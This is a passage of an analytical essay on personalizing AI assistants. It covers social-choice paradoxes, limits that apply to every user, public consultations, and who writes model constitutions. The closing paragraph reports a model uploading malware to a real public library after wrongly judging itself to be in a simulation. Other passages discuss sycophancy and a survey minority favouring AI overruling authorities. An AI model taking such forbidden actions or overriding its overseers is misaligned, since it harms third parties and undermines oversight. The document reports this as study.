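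Ordinary preference data would not reveal the problem. Ana compares only responses that her own assistant might give her, so her reward model learns that she likes partisan news but not how much she cares about the news Ben gets. Random dictatorship does slightly better if the person drawn decides what both assistants do. Each would choose partisan news for themselves and balanced news for the other, so each gets 2 on average. Balanced news for both is another compromise that random dictatorship never selects.

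The usual reply to Sen is that preferences about other people's private choices shouldn't count. The economist Julian Blau showed that the paradox arises only when people have such meddlesome preferences. Sen suggested that liberty may depend on people learning to respect each other's choices. If we ignore what Ana and Ben want for each other, partisan news gives each of them 1 and balanced news gives each of them 0, so personalization is best.

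The reply works well for Prude, who has no obvious stake in what Lewd reads, but less well for news, because Ben's vote affects Ana. And if Ben asked his assistant how to pick the lock on Ana's door, nobody would call her objection meddlesome. Ignoring meddlesome preferences therefore requires a rule that separates them from legitimate self-protection. The same rule has to apply to Ana and Ben, since each may regard the other as the meddler.

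Another reply is that people may trade their rights. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agreed not to, and both would get a result they prefer. In 1974, Allan Gibbard proposed a weaker kind of right that allows such bargains, and argued that it is compatible with respecting unanimous preferences. Ana and Ben could likewise agree to balanced news.

Such agreements are hard to enforce because conversations with an assistant are private. If Ana secretly switched back to partisan news, she would gain 4 instead of 3. Bargaining also becomes harder as the number of people grows. Suppose each of 1,000 users gains 1 if they get partisan news, plus up to 3 in proportion to how many of the others get balanced news. Everyone would be better off if all of them got balanced news, but if Ana switches to it, each of the other 999 users gains only 0.003. None of them has much reason to pay her to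 switch, although together they gain 3 and she loses only 1. A company that runs all the assistants could impose the agreement, but it would then be choosing for everybody.

### Who weighs the other people

All these cases fit one formula. An assistant that takes other people into account scores response y to prompt x for user u as

r(x, y, u) + Σⱼ wⱼ eⱼ(x, y)

where eⱼ is the response's effect on person j, and wⱼ is how much that effect counts. Setting every wⱼ to zero is also a way of weighing people, and it ignores everyone except the user. If Ana's and Ben's interests conflict, no choice of weights serves both of them fully.

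Personalization changes who decides how much each person's interests count. When Ana's assistant writes the review, her choices determine how much weight the waiter's interests get. When two assistants try to book the same room, the booking system favours the faster one. The computing teams did best when an agent in charge ranked everybody's jobs, and the clinic teams did best when the researchers told them which patients to prioritize. Under random dictatorship, the person drawn decides how much weight to give everyone else's interests.

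The earlier formal results don't remove the need for such weights. The theorem about competing providers assumes that no user's action affects another user. A floor on everyone's welfare could cover third parties, but the developer would have to estimate the interests of people who may never have supplied a comparison and decide how much of the users' welfare to give up for them.

The argument for personalization remains strong where these effects are negligible. Whether Ana's recipe comes as a list or as paragraphs makes no difference to Ben, so her assistant can follow her taste without weighing it against his. If the recipe is for a dinner that Ben will attend, her assistant can still lay it out as she likes, but it should account for his allergies when choosing ingredients.

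## Limits that apply to every user, and who sets them

Other people's interests are one reason to limit what an assistant does for Ana. Another is that her choices between responses may be a poor guide to her own interests. She might reward an assistant for praising a business plan when she is about to lose her savings on it. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) do not claim in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that a personalized assistant gives people what they would endorse on reflection. If either reason is sound, the user's preferences aren't all that should count, and some rules have to hold for every user.

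### Two ways to draw the boundary

Gârbacea's bounded personalization sorts an assistant's behaviour into three categories:

- **Free to vary:** style, tone, length, format and how much expertise the assistant assumes.
- **Free to vary with safeguards:** value-laden or sensitive topics, emotionally charged conversations, and anything involving vulnerable people. Users must be able to see how the assistant adapts to them, control it and contest it.
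- **The same for everyone:** factual accuracy, safety-critical information, and content that harms other people.

The main test is who a behaviour affects. It can vary between users if it mostly affects the user, but not if it affects other people.

Kirk and colleagues propose setting limits in three tiers, where no tier can permit what a higher one forbids. The law is the highest tier and rules out things like incitement to genocide. Each company then adds its own limits, for reasons that may include ethics, community norms and profit. Users can adapt whatever is left, such as reading level. Under this scheme, one company might let users have an assistant that tells "anti-woke" jokes while another allows only centrist politics.

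### Four hard cases

Suppose Ana asks whether she can take two medicines together, and wants a short answer with no warnings. If the combination is dangerous, nearly all the harm falls on her, so the test of external effects would allow the answer she wants. But Gârbacea keeps safety-critical information the same for everyone, and at one point extends this category to content that could harm the users themselves. That is sensible, but it rests on a different principle from the test of external effects. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which Kirk and colleagues mention, restricts freedom only to protect others.

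Showing everyone a warning also has a downside, since nurses may find it tedious. Gârbacea lets assistants adapt freely to expertise. If a needless warning harms a nurse by 1 unit and a missing one harms a layperson by 50, the assistant should drop the warning for self-described nurses only if fewer than about one in fifty of them aren't nurses. Whoever decides when to drop the warning has to set these values, even if only implicitly.

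If every effect on other people ruled out personalization, an assistant could never adapt to anyone's politics. The strongest case against a tax, for example, may change Ana's vote, and her vote affects everybody. Gârbacea avoids this problem by putting value-laden topics in the middle category, and Kirk and colleagues leave them to each company. OpenAI relies on consent, since its model should take a side only if someone explicitly asks. This protects Ana from persuasion she didn't ask for, but it doesn't protect Ben, who is affected by her vote either way.

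It is also unclear what a user agrees to by asking for one side's arguments. Ana may not expect the assistant to choose arguments that work on women of her age. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) reports that in the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information.

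Flattery looks like a matter of tone, and mostly affects the person who wants it. But Tomašev and colleagues describe a process that could make it harmful without the user noticing. Their mathematical model covers any assistant that reinforces what its user already values. Let V be the user's values, M the assistant's estimate of them, and E the values that would best suit the user's circumstances. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. The user moves a fraction α of the way towards M, under the assistant's influence, and a fraction w towards E, by learning from experience. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, and we leave out friends' influence and random exploration, the gaps settle at

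V − M = v/λ

E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

With v = 0.01 and λ = w = 0.1, an assistant with no influence leaves the user 0.1 behind their circumstances. With α = 0.2, the user falls 0.3 behind. The gap between user and assistant is 0.1 in both cases, and in this model people's use of the assistant depends only on that gap. They therefore rely on it as much as before even though it serves them worse, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "trust trap". The researchers assumed the assistant's influence rather than measuring it, so the model shows only that such a trap is possible.

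Anthropic already limits flattery for the user's own sake. The Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which tells them to avoid sycophancy and to care about users' "overall flourishing". Gârbacea would appeal to users' meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer or be exposed to. For example, many people would rather not live in a filter bubble. Meta-preferences can justify limiting flattery for someone who enjoys it but wishes they didn't, but they give no reason to refuse someone who has thought about it and still wants to be flattered.

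Factual accuracy seems the easiest limit to defend, except when the facts are in dispute. Suppose historians' estimates of the deaths in a war run from 200,000 to 600,000, and users in the two opposing countries favour opposite ends of the range. Personalized answers would give users in each country the estimates they favour. It seems better to give everyone the range and the reasons for it, but then somebody has to decide whose estimates count. If one government's official figure is 50,000, including it would widen the range shown to users in both countries.

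Asking who is affected is therefore a useful first test, but it doesn't settle any of these cases. Each needs a further rule about self-harm, consent, reflection or evidence, and people disagree about those rules too.

### The regress argument

This disagreement leads to an argument that personalization and random dictatorship only move aggregation up a level:

1. Someone has to choose the limits, the features that may vary, the raters whose data train the shared parts of the model, and the weights in any lottery.
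2. People disagree about these choices.
3. Each choice binds every user.
4. Turning people's differing preferences into one choice for all of them is aggregation.
5. So both proposals still need aggregation.

The first premise is hard to deny, because having no limits is also a choice that affects everyone. The choice of raters matters too. Kirk and colleagues complain of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", where alignment typically depends on feedback from fewer than 100 people working under a few developers' guidelines.

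In Freedman's system, a jury of personalized reward models ranks several possible responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. The simulated jurors had moral outlooks meant to represent the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Both the membership of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change the result, so such choices can matter even when every person has their own reward model.

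Letting users set their own limits doesn't help, because a limit that a user can switch off doesn't protect other people from that user. If people vote on the limits, someone still has to choose the voting rule and the voters, and people may disagree about those choices too. In practice, the decision falls to whoever has the power to make it, which is usually the company.

The fourth premise needs a qualification, because a company that sets limits without considering anyone else's preferences is imposing its own rather than aggregating preferences. The argument therefore leaves a choice between aggregation and imposition, and advocates of personalization hardly want imposition.

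### Is the remaining problem smaller?

An advocate of personalization can accept that some limits apply to every user and still argue that it leaves users far fewer decisions to make together. Suppose users disagree about twenty features of an assistant. Training on pooled preferences settles all twenty for everyone. If fifteen can vary by user, users only have to decide together which five features to share and how to set them.

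This is a real gain, but counting decisions exaggerates it. Suppose each of the fifteen personalized decisions is worth 1 unit to a user and each of the five limits is worth 10. Personalization would then settle three quarters of the disputes, but these would account for only 15 of the 65 units, less than a quarter of the total value. These numbers are invented, but decisions about medical warnings or political persuasion probably do matter more than decisions about bullet points.

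### Do people agree about limits?

The second premise would fail if people agreed about limits even though they disagree about answers. Several public consultations bear on this.

In OpenAI's 2025 survey about its Model Spec, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to between 5 and 20 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These last topics raise questions about what an assistant may say at all, which is where limits that apply to every user most need agreement.

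Participants can also agree with the Model Spec more often than they agree with each other. If each participant's choice between two responses matches the Model Spec's ranking 80% of the time, and they depart from it independently, two participants agree with each other only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). However, OpenAI deliberately chose prompts on which the best answer might be subjective, and people would presumably agree far more about whether an assistant should help someone plan a murder.

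Participants also judged each behaviour in isolation. OpenAI gives the example of people judging erotica without considering children's safety. People who agree under these conditions may disagree once they have to weigh one principle against another.

Larger consultations have found agreement on broad principles. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes six dialogues in 2025 with over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries. Participants widely wanted transparency, explanations, ways to challenge decisions, and guardrails on personal agents, though their preferences varied by region and culture. Many opposed even the basic limit that AI should follow existing rules and authorities, with 28% saying it should overrule them when it calculates that doing so would lead to a better outcome. In a separate exercise, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives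 reached over 70% consensus on what counts as political bias. That is encouraging on such a divisive subject, though people could still disagree about particular answers.

Discussion may help people find conditions they can accept. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents. *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that they received balanced briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Companies including Meta and Microsoft collaborated on the forum, and academics and non-profit groups checked the materials. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants were wary of agents handling high-risk medical or financial tasks, but less so if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them rather than guessing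 from location or language. Both results support personalization within limits, at least in these two countries.

Some of this agreement may come from familiarity with existing products. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) studied how people judge a chatbot's refusals. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in people's ethical judgements, and the user's intentions explained 0.04%. The study concludes that what models do strongly shapes what people think models should do. If so, when a company consults the public about its limits, the answers may partly reflect the company's own earlier decisions.

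A company's rules may differ from those the public would choose, even when members of the public largely agree with each other. In an earlier experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a representative sample of American adults helped write principles for a model, with relatively little polarization. Anthropic found that the result overlapped by only about 50% with the constitution its staff had written for Claude. The public version put more weight on impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Some of the difference may come from the subjective decisions Anthropic's staff had to make when turning people's statements into principles.

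### Can a fair procedure settle the limits?

Gârbacea replies that legal systems establish rules even though people's values differ, and that open deliberation and contestable procedures could do the same for AI. People often accept a law they voted against. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes such a procedure, a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly chosen citizens who would select three constitutions for AI models. Frazier would tie that selection to federal contracts.

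A randomly drawn council could make the limits more legitimate without collecting everyone's rankings of every possible rulebook. But it would still have to combine its members' differing views into one choice, and the result would depend partly on who was drawn. If 55% of the public favours some limit, a random panel of 100 has about a 13% chance of containing a majority against it.

Limits written as principles bring a further difficulty because, as Conitzer and colleagues point out, combining people's judgements can lead to logically inconsistent conclusions. Suppose three panel members vote on whether assistants should give out dosage tables for a strong painkiller.

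| | The tables could help someone overdose | Assistants should withhold anything that could help someone overdose | Assistants should withhold the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Assistants therefore withhold the tables if the panel votes on the premises, but not if it votes on the conclusion. Because the voting procedure decides the outcome, it needs a justification that people who dislike the outcome can accept.

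A procedure also has to allow for revision. Freedman imagines that researchers had built a widely used AI in 1956 with values that could not be changed. Most people would now find those values repressive, however fairly the researchers had consulted the public at the time.

### Can users leave?

The third premise is that the limits bind every user. But Ana can escape OpenAI's limits by switching to Claude, and the two companies guide their models differently. AI Frontiers' *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* contrasts Claude's constitution, which describes an ideal character, with OpenAI's Model Spec, which gives more explicit directions. Conitzer and colleagues note that a group that feels badly served could also pool its resources and build its own system.

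Switching companies works best for limits that protect the user and badly for limits that protect other people. If Ana wants more flattery than one company allows, she can look for another, and the risk is mostly hers. But the waiter in her restaurant review gains nothing from one company's rule against false accusations if she can get the review written elsewhere, and companies that compete for users have a reason to relax such rules. Only a limit that binds all companies would protect him, and setting that limit again means making one choice for everyone.

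Some people affected by a model can't switch to another because someone else chose it. AI Frontiers points out that a congressional office may overlook different policy options depending on whether it uses Claude, Grok or ChatGPT. The people who live under the resulting law had no say in which model the office used.

### Who sets the limits now

Companies set most of the limits, within the law. According to Infobae, OpenAI writes the Model Spec, developers direct their apps within its limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. thezvi notes that the Model Spec remains the only source of root-level rules, which neither developers nor users can override. The public can influence these rules, but OpenAI says that changes are less likely the higher a rule stands in the hierarchy, so public input has the least effect on the rules that bind everybody.

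Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. The Harvard Gazette reports that more than a dozen outside reviewers commented on it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. One reviewer, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic openly acknowledges that it isn't a constitution "flowing from the governed". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document doesn't specify who has to approve changes to it. Microsoft's own code, published in September 2026, shares basic norms with Anthropic's, such as not deceiving users and not helping with crimes, but the two differ over whether a model might have moral status.

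Governments have begun to take an interest in the values of AI models as well as in illegal content. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (2026) describes American executive orders and procurement rules that concern these values. It also warns that regulating what companies write in their constitutions raises problems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

Training determines how far the limits hold, whoever writes them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet and had uploaded malware to a real public software library, where it was online for less than an hour. The upload arguably broke one of the constitution's "hard constraints", which are supposed to hold whatever anyone asks.
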